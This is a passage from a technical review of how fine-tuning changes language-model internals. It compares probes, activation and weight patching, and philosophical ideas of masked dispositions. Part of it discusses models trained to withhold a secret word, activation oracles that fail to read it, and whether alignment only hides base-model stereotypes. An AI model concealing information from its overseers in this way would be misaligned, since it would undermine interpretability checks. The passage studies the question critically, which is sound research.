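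A large fall in variance usually had little effect on decodability. In 172 runs, the nuisance information's share of the variance fell below a tenth of its original value, and in 153 of those runs $R$ was still 0.9 or higher.

The smaller variance makes the information harder for a new readout to learn. Li and colleagues froze the tuned networks and trained a new linear readout to report the nuisance variable. The readout took 154 to 244 steps to reach 95% of the attainable reward on a base model and 233 to 432 steps after anchored training. After unanchored RL, it needed at least 943 steps and sometimes didn't reach 95% within the 2,000-step limit. After SFT, it never reached 95% within that limit. In one network where the variance had fallen by a factor of 200, a probe still recovered the nuisance belief with an $R^2$ of 0.93, but the new readout learned no faster than on an untrained network.

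A calculation with one activation shows why. Let the activation be $c\,y$, where $y$ is the target and has variance 1. With plain gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$, the fraction of the target that the readout still misses after $t$ steps is

$$(1 - \eta c^2)^t.$$

Slow relearning is poor evidence of erasure, because reducing the variance $c^2$ also slows relearning. If $\eta c^2$ is 0.02, the readout learns 95% of the target in about 150 steps. Reducing $c^2$ by a factor of 200 raises that to about 30,000. An optimiser that rescales its updates would narrow the gap.

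### Tests in Qwen models

Li and colleagues ran two tests on pretrained language models. The first compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B. Each model read 20,000 symbols from a hidden Markov model it had never seen, and probes recovered the belief state it had formed from the prompt. Post-training changed the probes' best $R^2$ by at most 0.05 for the belief state and at most 0.06 for the invisible part, with three exceptions in the smallest model. The effective rank, a measure of how many directions the activations spread over, fell by 12% to 19% in the later half of the network, but the invisible part's share of the variance rose.

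This is further evidence that effective rank can drop without a loss of information, but it does not isolate the effect of any one objective. There was no particular reason for post-training to affect beliefs about an invented process, so their survival is weak evidence of what happens to information that training acts on directly.

In the second test, which controlled the objective, the researchers put sequences from the main task into the prompts of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, with six letters as symbols, and trained low-rank adapters with GRPO. With $\beta$ of 0.3 or more, the slope against the reference model's log-odds returned to between 1.00 and 1.08 within 1,000 steps. At $\beta = 0.04$, the slope first rose to between six and nine. In the one run they continued, it returned to the reference model's value between steps 4,000 and 10,000. A short training run can therefore end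 far from the optimum that the anchor defines.

Without an anchor, the language models amplified the base model's preferences ten to twenty times, whereas the small transformers mostly lost them. If the base model preferred one of two equally rewarded letters by 60% to 40%, multiplying its log-odds by ten would raise that to about 98%. Removing the anchor therefore made the language models' decisions more sensitive to the nuisance variable. Li and colleagues do not know why the two kinds of network moved in opposite directions. In general, without an anchor, the reward does not determine whether a network will use such information more or less.

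The language-model tests did not include SFT, so the matched-reward result comes only from the small networks. The tests also used synthetic sequences and covered only models of up to 4 billion parameters from a single family. The size of these effects in ordinary post-training has not been measured.

### How many weights change

RL also changes fewer weights than SFT, although this difference is little help in identifying which internal mechanism changed. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released checkpoints and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights were unchanged after RL, in which they include DPO, compared with only 6% to 15% after SFT. The weights that RL changed were spread over nearly all the weight matrices in every layer, so RL had changed weights both before and after any intermediate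 point in the network.

Training data close to the model's own outputs mattered more than the KL penalty for keeping weights unchanged. SFT on correct answers the model had produced itself left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. The KL penalty does not seem to explain why weights stay unchanged. In a controlled GRPO run, 69.8% of them stayed the same with the penalty and gradient clipping, and 68.8% without them.

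The exact percentages are doubtful because Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Language models usually store weights in bfloat16, a number format that is finer for small values than for large ones, so a weight below about 0.002 can move to the next storable value and still count as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a test that scales with the size of the weight and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL, and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. RL still changes fewer weights than SFT, but more weights change than the first estimates suggested.

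A weight can also receive gradients during training and still count as unchanged. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step of RL, while about 99% of the stored values stay the same. A weight of 0.01 has to move by roughly 0.00004 before its stored value changes. A typical step at RL's low learning rates is about 0.000003, so the change would take some 13 steps in the same direction. RL usually runs at lower learning rates than SFT, so the learning rate, rather than the objective, may explain part of the contrast between them. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that most of the apparent sparsity disappeared at a higher learning rate, although separate RL runs from the same model still tended to change the same weights.

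Activations can also look almost unchanged after RL. *PRISM* (2026) compares models before and after RL in three model families and reports a centred kernel alignment above 0.998 at every layer. This score gives most weight to directions with high variance. In Li and colleagues' networks, the nuisance information often had very little variance, so a network could encode or use it quite differently without changing such a score much.

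### Refusal after different kinds of training

The training method also affects how a model comes to refuse harmful requests. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models with 8 to 9 billion parameters in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, a preference method without a reference model. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions after ordinary SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one after SFT with reasoning. The methods also differed in how much refusal depended on attention heads and MLP blocks, though this varied between model families.

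None of the three objectives contains a KL anchor, so the divergence is consistent with Li and colleagues' account but doesn't test it. The training data also differed. ORPO needs pairs of answers, and Nguyen and colleagues trained it on a separate, smaller set drawn entirely from a safety dataset, whereas most of the SFT examples were ordinary requests. Some of the difference between ORPO and the other two methods may therefore come from the data rather than the objective.

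## Why unchanged representations do not show unchanged dispositions

After supervised fine-tuning, Li and colleagues' small networks still encoded information that their decisions had largely stopped using. Someone who saw only the probe results might have concluded that the networks had kept their old preferences and merely stopped showing them. They might conclude the same when a probe finds the same stereotype, or the same withheld answer, in a chat model and its base model.

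1. The base model is disposed to give a certain answer to prompts of some kind.
2. The tuned model represents the information behind that answer just as the base model does.
3. Therefore, the tuned model is still disposed to give the answer and merely hides it.

### The missing premise

The conclusion follows only if the tuned model also uses the information as the base model did. In the earlier example, a feature with an activation of 3 and a readout weight of 2 gave an output of 5, which meant "yes". If training changes the weight to −2, the output becomes −7, which means "no". A probe finds an activation of 3 in both networks, but no part of the tuned network computes a "yes" that another part then hides. The same may be true of Laubrock's models, whose answers often ranked texts in the wrong order even though probes could separate the texts.

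The argument still fails if we add the missing premise, that the whole representation and the whole readout are the same in both models. Their outputs would then be the same too, leaving no change in behaviour to explain. If the behaviour has changed and the representations match exactly, the readout must have changed.

Real probes test for one feature at a few positions, so the difference may instead lie in another feature the model represents, such as one that promotes refusal. To argue that the old disposition is still there, one needs the narrower premise that part of the old readout still produces the old answer and something else overrides it, and a probe on the representation can't establish that.

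A changed representation doesn't show a changed disposition either. If the readout compensates exactly, as it did for the rotated state in the worked example, the two networks are disposed to give the same answers to every prompt. Li and colleagues' anchored networks came close to this. Two networks that give the same answers can still respond differently to further training, or to a steering vector taken from the original network. Whether they share all their dispositions depends on whether those responses count as dispositions too.

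### Masks, finks and antidotes

Philosophers have long asked how an object can have a disposition that it doesn't show. On the simplest account, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls this the simple conditional analysis and credits C. B. Martin with refuting it.

*Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird, 2004) describes a version of Martin's electro-fink, an imagined device that cuts a live wire off from its generator whenever a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live until then, but it would not conduct electricity if a conductor touched it. Bird contrasts this with an antidote, such as the dimercaprol that may save someone who has swallowed arsenic. The arsenic is still as poisonous as before. A fink removes the physical basis of the disposition, whereas an antidote leaves the basis in place and interferes with the other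 conditions that the effect requires.

Johnston (1992), in *How to Speak of the Colors*, calls this kind of interference masking. He imagines a fragile cup with packing inside that keeps it from deforming and so from shattering. He also describes mimicking, using the example of an angel who shatters a sturdy gold chalice whenever someone drops it, so the chalice breaks without being fragile.

| Case | Philosophical example | Possible counterpart in a language model |
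|---|---|---|
| Removed | A glass-blower anneals a joint to make it less fragile | Training sets a feature's readout weight to 0 in every context |
| Finked | A device disconnects a live wire at the first touch | A service passes sensitive requests to a different model |
| Masked | Packing keeps a fragile cup from shattering | A separate filter blocks the model's answer |
| Mimicked | An angel shatters a sturdy chalice | A researcher forces a neuron to fire, and the model swears |

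Mimicking is a problem for experiments that try to reveal a hidden disposition, such as Lee and colleagues' reactivation of GPT-2's toxic neurons.

Johnston requires a mask to be extrinsic to the object. The packing is inside the cup but is not part of it. Similarly, an instruction at the start of a prompt affects the computation in every layer but is not part of the model's weights. A model that swears unless an instruction forbids it is still disposed to swear when the instruction is present. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so it is not a mask under Johnston's definition.

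### When a permanent internal mask counts as removal

Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue that an object lacks a disposition if something intrinsic and relatively permanent would always prevent the disposition from showing. They compare two men. Joon's body doesn't make lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the lactose in milk, so he mixes some into his drinks. He is still lactose intolerant, and the added lactase is an antidote. Jim's body makes lactase, which does the same work, but nobody would describe him as lactose intolerant with a built-in antidote.

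Without a rule like this, objects would have far too many dispositions. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (Kittle, 2015) discusses an example by the philosopher Sungho Choi. Aluminium has the kind of microstructure that disposes metals to rust, but its first contact with oxygen produces a skin of oxide that protects the rest. It would be odd to say that aluminium is disposed to rust and that the skin masks this disposition. By the same reasoning, a model whose weights prevent the old answer on every prompt lacks the old disposition, however much of the old machinery survives. Undoing the fine-tuning would produce a different model, so what that model would do doesn't show what the fine-tuned one is disposed to do.

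Some examples support the opposite answer, because the interference is internal and the disposition still seems to be there. Bird himself describes an irascible man who thinks anger is a sin and bites his tongue when provoked. The self-control is his own, but he remains irascible. The example is persuasive because the process leading to an angry response begins before he stops it. A model that forms the old answer in its middle layers and cancels it in a late layer would resemble this man more than it would resemble aluminium. The view also offers a simple explanation of why removing a few neurons or retraining briefly sometimes restores an old behaviour, which is that training had not removed the disposition altogether.

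Handfield and Bird discuss Michael Fara's compromise, that an internal mask can leave a disposition in place if the mask is temporary. Suppose lemons give someone a stomach-ache, but drinking a glass of milk beforehand prevents it. On Fara's view, this person is still disposed to get stomach-aches from lemons after drinking the milk, but not after an operation that permanently improves their digestion. Fine-tuning is more like the operation, because the new weights stay until someone changes them.

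Another way to argue that the disposition remains is to assign it to a part of the object. A pile of uranium above critical mass is disposed to melt down. With boron rods and a fail-safe mechanism that drops them into the pile, the whole assembly no longer has this disposition, although Handfield and Bird say that the uranium keeps it. A model with a low-rank adapter is a close parallel, because the original weights would give the old answers on their own but the model with its adapter would not. Fine-tuning that updates all the weights leaves no such separate part.

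Even where an analyst can separate the parts, Handfield and Bird see a further difficulty, which they call the privileging problem. A pocket calculator's processor may be able to add numbers that are too long for its memory and display, but we would still need a reason to say that the processor alone, rather than the processor together with the memory, determines what the calculator is disposed to do. Similarly, someone who says that a network's first 20 layers contain its real disposition and that the remaining 12 only mask it needs a reason for dividing the network there. The disposition attributed to the network depends on where it is divided, as does whether a change is labeled rewriting or gating.

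Much of the disagreement disappears once the circumstances are specified. In Kittle's example, a metal rod breaks when dropped in a laboratory at 10 to 20 kelvin but not when dropped in a kitchen. In both places, the rod has the disposition to break at very low temperatures and lacks the disposition to break at room temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a similar reply to the masking examples, on which a packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without its packing.

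For Gemma 2, this means the tuned model usually isn't disposed to state an occupation's average IQ when asked plainly, but often is when five invented examples come first. Neither disposition is a hidden form of the other. Kittle also lets dispositions vary in strength, so two opposing ones can coexist in the same circumstances if neither has to show itself most of the time. This suits language models, which often sample their answers and so may refuse a request in some runs and comply in others.

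Handfield and Bird's answer seems right for a model that never gives the old answer in any circumstances of interest, but showing this would take far more than a few prompts. If the old answer returns in some contexts, the disposition is better described as "conditional on context" than as "removed" or "masked". Evidence that the disposition survives must then include the circumstances in which it manifests, which a probe does not identify.

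### Information that is present but unused

The missing premise matters because networks don't use everything they encode. Hu and colleagues cite two 2021 studies that showed this early on. Ravichander and colleagues found that models can encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how important the information is to the model's behaviour. Similarly, in a 2018 study of human vision, Grootswagers and colleagues could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object.

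Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between causality and decodability in one network. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them like tokens, to count black shapes. An additional position, the CLS token, gathers information from the whole image. They copied activations between an image with two shapes and the same image with one shape removed, and trained probes to predict the total count from a single position.

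In the final layers, probes on a single shape's patch were over 90% accurate, but replacing that patch's activation didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, yet replacing the activation at the patch of a shape that appeared in both images could change the answer from 1 to 2. By the middle layers, probes could also decode the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy, but replacing that token's activation changed the answer only in the final layers.

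The architecture probably explains part of this. If the final classifier uses only the CLS token, as is usual in such networks, no patch can affect the answer after the last attention step, whatever it encodes. Replacing the CLS token in the middle layers may have no effect because attention keeps adding information to it from the recipient image's patches. Replacing one patch may also do nothing because others carry the same information. The experiment therefore shows that the network doesn't use the count at particular positions and depths, not that it ignores the count altogether. Huang and Chang studied only one trained network, with 20 pairs of images.

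In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B not to say a secret word. Each copy had one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". Some copies learned to give hints without naming the word, and others learned to refuse requests for it. Linear probes identified the word almost perfectly, even from unrelated conversations.

A model that gives good hints must be using the word, so this is not yet a case of unused information. Bersia and Gaintseva also warn that the probes may have identified the individual fine-tuned copy instead of the word, because activations from the same copies appeared in both the probes' training and test data.

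Their better example is the activation oracle they used to examine these models. The oracle is another copy of Qwen3-8B with an adapter, trained to answer questions in ordinary language about activations that researchers insert into it. When the activations came from the hinting models trained only on the word game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret word named it only 35% of the time. The failure was specific to the word. Given activations from a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle assigned "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one.

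The original oracle could name the word, so the inserted activations must have contained it in a usable form. A probe could still identify the word well above chance from the failing oracles' late activations. Removing the adapter's changes in layers 18 to 23 raised the word's probability more than removing them anywhere else. This evidence suggests that the readout had stopped turning the information into an answer.

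Nobody had trained these oracles to keep the word secret. They had the same training questions and differed only in which model supplied the activations. The secret word was present throughout an oracle's training, so the oracle may have learned to treat it as background. A gap between what a probe can decode and what a model outputs is therefore not by itself a sign of concealment.

### Stated and implicit attitudes

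Psychologists measure explicit attitudes by asking people about them, and implicit attitudes indirectly, for instance through word-association tasks. A tuned model may similarly reject a stereotype but still pair words along its lines. If a probe finds the same association in the base and tuned models, this shows only that the association is available. It does not confirm that the pairings reveal what the model really prefers. A model has to represent a stereotype in some way to recognise it in a sentence, to report that people hold it, or to reject it, so the same encoding can serve both agreement and disagreement.

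*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B on explicit and implicit tests of racial stereotyping. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Implicit prompts asked it to assign "black" or "white" to such words. Tuning lowered agreement with the stereotypes from 49.6% to 8.1%, but it raised the share of stereotyped pairings from 64.1% to 91.4%, where random pairing would give 50%. If tuning had only hidden a fixed attitude, the pairings should have stayed about the same.

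When the prompt introduced "black" and "white" as colours, the tuned model made stereotyped pairings 93.6% of the time, almost the same as without the introduction. When the prompt used names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake" instead, the share fell to 38.5%, which is below chance. The tuned model may therefore associate guilt and weapons with the colour black rather than with Black people. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. That is a sensible standard for judging possible harm, but meeting it doesn't show that the model has a hidden attitude towards people.

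Sun and colleagues used the smaller Llama 3 8B to study how the models represented the ambiguous words. They copied the activations for "black" and "white" from the pairing prompts into a question asking whether a placeholder referred to race or colour. Their score is the resulting rise in the probability of "color" minus the rise for "race", averaged over layers, so a positive score means the activations favour colour.

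| Source of the activations | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing prompts with "black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| The same words introduced as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Pairing prompts with names | −0.038 | −0.345 |

Tuning seems to have made the ambiguous words evoke colour more than race, although the model still represents race when names make it clear. This would be a context-dependent change in the representation. But each model appears to have interpreted its own activations, so the score mixes what the activations encode with how the later layers use them. The tuned model might output "color" for the same activations that its base model treats as ambiguous. Inserting each model's activations into the other would help separate these possibilities.

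Sun and colleagues propose that the safeguards the model learned in tuning are activated when it represents race, but not when it represents only colour. To test this, they replaced the activations for "black" and "white" in the tuned 8B model with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white." Stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and the replacement worked best in early layers. This shows that the inserted activations affect the answer, but it does not show that they do so by triggering safeguards.

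The researchers also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that treat the words as racial terms, which lowered stereotyped pairings to 42.4%. This result is weaker evidence for the mechanism, because the example answers discuss racial bias and could have taught the model caution directly. The tuned 8B model, whose internals the researchers examined, also gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. It therefore showed little of the restraint that the safeguards are supposed to explain.

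The tuned 70B model is disposed to reject the stereotypes when asked whether it agrees with them, to make stereotyped pairings when the words are ambiguous, and to avoid those pairings when the prompt uses names. Calling the ambiguous pairings its real attitude raises the privileging problem again, because we would need a reason to choose that task over the other two, and finding the association in the base model isn't one.

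### What is left of the superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with users. The claim about knowledge fits much of the evidence from open models. Probes often transfer from base models to tuned ones, and directions learned from a base model can control refusal in its chat version. There are exceptions, such as OLMo 2's improved encoding of negation.

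Whether the claim about abilities holds depends on what counts as an ability. The OLMo 2 base model already encoded information about who had written a text, but its answers distinguished AI-written from human-written news only after Laubrock trained it on correctly labelled examples. Pretraining supplied much of the ability if that means encoding the necessary information, but fine-tuning supplied it if that means giving the right answer, since the difference between right and wrong answers is not a matter of style.

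"Superficial" can also suggest that a change is small, confined to the last layers, or easy to reverse. Such a change could still matter to what the model is disposed to do. DPO more than halved GPT-2's toxicity score while hardly changing its weights, and the changes in authorship judgments in Laubrock's study depended on early layers.

Even if pretraining supplied all of a model's knowledge, the base model's attitudes need not persist beneath the tuned model's answers. A base model learns to continue text by many writers, so it may have no single set of attitudes for tuning to hide. On the explicit prompts, the Llama 3 70B base model agreed with the stereotypes about half the time, which may be little more than guessing.

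## Experiments that tell the cases apart

A probe replaces the network's own readout, so the probe's accuracy cannot show how fine-tuning affected that readout. To find out whether the representations or the readout changed, a researcher can swap readouts between the base and tuned models.

### The two-way swap

Swapping the halves of the base and tuned networks gives two hybrids. One applies the tuned readout to the base state, $g_1(h_0(x))$, and the other applies the base readout to the tuned state, $g_0(h_1(x))$. In the worked example, the feature has an activation of 3, the readout weight is 2 and the bias is −1.

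| Change | Base model | Base state, tuned readout | Tuned state, base readout | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature shrunk to 0.3 | 5 | 5 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Weight cut to 0.2 | 5 | −0.4 | 5 | −0.4 |
| Feature shrunk to 1, weight cut to 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature shrunk to 0.3, weight raised to 20 | 5 | 59 | −0.4 | 5 |

The first two tuned models give the same output on every prompt, but the swaps distinguish them.

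The third row shows an interaction between the two halves. Changing only the state lowers the output by 4, and changing only the readout lowers it by 3. Changing both lowers it by 5, not 7. The interaction is the difference,

$$I = g_1(h_1) - g_1(h_0) - g_0(h_1) + g_0(h_0),$$

which is 2 here. It means that the effect of the new state depends on which readout receives it, so there is no unique way to divide the total change between the halves. In the fourth row, $I$ is −48.6 although the behaviour hasn't changed at all. The tuned readout has adapted to the smaller feature and overreacts to the original one.

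An interaction can also come from the scale of measurement. Suppose a model gives an answer with log-odds of 4, each half on its own lowers them by 2, and both together lower them by 4. The effects add exactly on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, each half lowers 0.98 to 0.88, but both together lower it to 0.50, which is more than the sum of the separate drops. Interactions are therefore safer to compute from log-odds or another graded score than from accuracy.

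Running only one of the swaps can give the wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why, for patches between two prompts. If a behaviour needs both A and B, restoring A alone in a broken run has no effect, while breaking A alone in a working run destroys the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, while breaking A alone has no effect. The same applies to patches between models. If a new refusal needs both a new state and a new readout, the tuned state will not make the base readout refuse, and a researcher who ran only that swap would wrongly dismiss the state. The reverse swap would show that the state matters, because the tuned readout stops refusing when it receives the base state. In the negation results for Gemma 3 4B, the new statement states were likewise necessary but not sufficient.

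### What each change predicts

The next table extends the example to the other changes. In each row, training makes only the named change and leaves the other half of the network as it was. The rotation is 30°. Suppression subtracts 4 from the activation when $c = 1$, sets negative results to 0, and can happen before or after the cut. The column "Effect of adding 1" shows how much the tuned model's output changes when a researcher adds 1 along the feature's direction at the cut (the old direction, if training erased the feature). In the base model, this addition always raises the output by 2.

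| Change | Fresh probe | Transferred probe | Feature size | Base state, tuned readout | Tuned state, base readout | Effect of adding 1 | Behaviour across contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | works | somewhat weaker | 3, along a new direction | 5 | 4.2 | 1.7 | slightly weaker everywhere |
| Erasure | fails | fails | 0 | 5 | −1 | 2 | feature has no effect anywhere |
| Rescaling | works | same ranking, smaller scores | 0.3 | 5 | −0.4 | 2 | weaker everywhere |
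| Reweighting | works | works | 3 | −0.4 | 5 | 0.2 | weaker everywhere |
| Suppression before the cut | works fully only if c = 0 | works fully only if c = 0 | 0 if c = 1 | 5 | −1 if c = 1 | 2 | normal if c = 0 |
| Suppression after the cut | works | works | 3 | −1 if c = 1 | 5 | 0 if c = 1 | normal if c = 0 |

No single column separates all the rows. The swaps distinguish changes before the cut from changes after it, but erasure and strong rescaling look almost the same in them. An unpenalised probe, fresh or transferred, can tell those two apart because it fails after erasure but still ranks the prompts correctly after rescaling. Erasure and suppression before the cut look alike in every column if all the prompts have $c = 1$. Anyone claiming erasure therefore needs to have looked for contexts where the feature still works.

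The rotation row is the least reliable, because a transferred probe often works better after a real rotation than the angle predicts. If the readout has also adapted, as in Li, Zheng and colleagues' anchored networks, the tuned model gives 5 again and both swaps give 4.2. If training reverses the sign of the readout weight, adding 1 lowers the output by 2.

"Equal size" needs some care in a transformer. Normalisation divides the residual stream by its length, so adding the same vector has more effect in the model with the shorter stream. A fairer comparison feeds the base state to both readouts and adds the same vector $\delta$ to it:

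$$g_0(h_0 + \delta) - g_0(h_0) \quad\text{and}\quad g_1(h_0 + \delta) - g_1(h_0).$$

Any difference between these two numbers comes from the readouts, because everything that enters them is identical.

### An order for the tests

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patches, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, before moving to smaller components. Their advice suggests the following order for experiments on fine-tuned networks.

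1. Measure the behaviour in both models with a graded score, on identical prompts, in several contexts and wordings. If the models differ only in some contexts, suppression becomes a candidate.
2. Check that the two models share coordinates and that the hybrids still predict ordinary text.
3. Swap the full state in both directions at several layers.
4. Where a swap matters, repeat it for selected positions and then for smaller components.
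5. At those layers and positions, fit fresh and transferred probes and measure the feature's size.
6. Intervene on the feature in both readouts, alongside control directions.
7. Exchange weights if the aim is to find where training stored the change.

Running swaps before probes narrows the search. A network has thousands of combinations of layer and position, and a probe can find information at many of them that doesn't affect the answer. Many studies start with probes instead, which take less compute than swaps.

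The final claim should also be tested on prompts that were not used to choose the layer, the positions or the feature. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring with a narrow set of prompts and confirming with a broad one, because a patch shows only what affects the difference between the two runs being compared.

### Sweeping layers and positions

A layer sweep repeats the swap at different depths, taking the first $\ell$ layers from the tuned model and the rest from the base model. As $\ell$ grows, the output should move from the base model's answer towards the tuned model's. The layers where it moves most are the ones whose new weights matter for this behaviour, at least when the layers above them come from the base model.

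The ends of the sweep provide a check on the code. A hybrid with none or all of its layers exchanged should behave almost exactly like one of the original models. Laubrock found that the sensitivity $d'$ of such hybrids was within 0.05 of the original in 15 of 16 cases, and the largest difference was 0.12. The match need not be perfect, because the embedding or the final normalisation and output layer still comes from the other model.

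Laubrock also measured perplexity on 40 texts, which stayed between 6.0 and 6.7 for the Apertus hybrids and between 8.2 and 9.4 for the OLMo 2 hybrids. The third check, centred kernel alignment, was at least 0.97 at the text positions in the three families that have checkpoints for every stage, but it fell as low as 0.42 in Gemma 3. Even the high values are weak evidence because, as he notes, the score is biased upward when computed on 238 texts in about 4,000 dimensions.

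Position-wise patching copies the residual stream from one model (the donor) into the other (the recipient) at chosen positions of the prompt. Laubrock separately patched the instruction, the text, everything after the text, only the question line, only the final position, and all positions together. Patching all positions is needed as a reference, because a subset's failure to transfer a change means little if even the complete state doesn't transfer it. In OLMo 2 at layer 8, patching all positions transferred only part of the change, because the change also depended on the layers above.

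Repeating the patching with the parts of the prompt in a different order is also useful. When the question comes last, the model processes the text before it receives the exact question. Laubrock's version puts the question first to test whether a change that appears tied to the question is actually tied to whatever follows the text.

### Patching weights

Activation patching shows where a change takes effect, which may be far from the weights that training altered. Suppose an attention head or neuron with weights $\theta$ computes $f_\theta(z)$ from its input $z$, with subscripts 0 and 1 for the base and tuned models. Copying the component's activation from the tuned model inserts $f_{\theta_1}(z_1)$, which reflects changes in earlier layers as well as any change in the component itself. Patching a head at layer 20 can therefore transfer the whole behaviour even if the head's weights never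 changed, because its input from a neuron at layer 5 has changed.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, instead copy a component's weights from the tuned model into the base model. The base model then applies the tuned component to its own input, computing $f_{\theta_1}(z_0)$. This has no effect for the unchanged head at layer 20, but it can produce the new signal for the neuron at layer 5. The method is in effect one direction of the two-way swap, applied to a single component.

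Researchers tested patching on instruction following in base and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. Long answers are hard to score after every small patch, so they measured changes in the model's activations instead. They ran the tuned model on prompts with and without an instruction, such as to write in capital letters, and took the average difference in its activations at one layer as a direction. They scored each patch by how far it moved the base model's state along this direction, as a share of the gap between the two models.

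On the capital-letters task, activation patching identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified MLP neurons in the early layers. Removing the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it, much less than restoring the early neurons did. Sun, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the neurons are probably a source of the new signal and that the heads gather it and pass it on. They also traced which neurons supply the 20 most important heads. Averaged over heads and tasks, about 35% of those neurons were ones that weight patching had also found directly.

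Some of the contrast between neurons and heads may come from which weights are exchanged. The method exchanges all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights but only a head's query and output weights, because several heads can share the same keys and values. A head whose key or value weights had changed would therefore look less important than it is. The method also needs an internal direction that reliably steers the base model, and one was found for only six of the benchmark's tasks.

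Patching components one at a time can miss changes that only work together. Removing a small group of the early neurons made performance collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Exact patching is also slow, taking about 25 hours to test every neuron in the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days in the 13-billion-parameter one. A gradient-based estimate took 6 and 28 seconds, respectively. Of the 1,000 neurons it ranked most important, 80% were also in the exact top 1,000 for the smaller model, but only 49% were for the larger one. The estimate is good enough to choose candidates, which exact patching can then test.

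### A weak case for a single layer

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, used patching between models to look for the effect of preference training. He replaced the hidden states at one layer of the base Llama 3.2 1B with those of the instruction-tuned version. Using 80 pairs of responses, each containing one that people had preferred, he measured how much the log-probability of the preferred response rose relative to the other. The effect was largest in the middle of the 16-layer network, and he concludes that alignment in this model is localised there.

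The evidence is weak. The paper says in one place that the model was tuned with supervised fine-tuning and in another that it was tuned with DPO, so it is unclear which method produced the result. It also reports that four components reproduce nearly the full effect, but gives their share of the variance as about 15% in the text and 0.986 in a table.

It is also odd that the effect peaks in the middle layers and then fades. If a patch replaces the whole residual stream after the last layer, only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain, so the patch should transfer almost the entire difference between the models. The fading suggests either that the middle hybrids overshoot both models or that the patches covered only part of the stream.

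Response length may also contribute, because the score sums log-probabilities over whole responses. If a hybrid loses 1 unit of log-probability on every token, a 200-token response falls by 200 and a 100-token response by only 100, a gap of 100 when the average effect in the four-component test was about 160. Disrupting the model would then look like a new preference for short answers. Comparing responses of equal length would remove this problem.

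Chaudhury's second argument is that a sparse regression gave a nonzero coefficient only to layer 8. Sparse regression often keeps one of several correlated predictors and drops the rest, and the distances between two models at neighbouring layers are likely correlated. The coefficient was also negative (−0.18), so larger differences at that layer went with smaller gains.

### When the expected feature is not enough

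A feature that fine-tuning clearly changed may still account for little of the change in behaviour. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with up to 95 months to add. The base model answered 36.3% of 1,074 questions correctly.

Earlier research found that the model represents the numbers in such questions partly as positions on circles. On a circle of period 10, 3, 13 and 23 share a position. Todd and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter solely to make these circles tidier at layer 18, and accuracy rose to 73.3%. An ordinary adapter, trained on the answers, reached 71.9% and also made the circles tidier.

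To test whether the tidier circles caused the improvement, the researchers copied the tuned model's coordinates on the circles, 14 dimensions in all, into the base model. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 37.3%, which is 3% of the gain from fine-tuning. They then subtracted the two models' activations on every question and found the directions in which the differences were largest.

| Directions copied from the geometry-trained model | Accuracy |
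|---|---|
| None | 36.3% |
| The 14 dimensions of the circles | 37.3% |
| Largest difference direction | 49.2% |
| 16 largest | 68.9% |
| 64 largest | 73.0% |

The 16 largest difference directions recovered 88% of the gain with almost the same number of dimensions as the circles. The adapter probably changed much more than its training target. It sat in the MLP of layer 4 and the target was at layer 18, so a change that made the circles cleaner could also alter everything else the layers in between compute.

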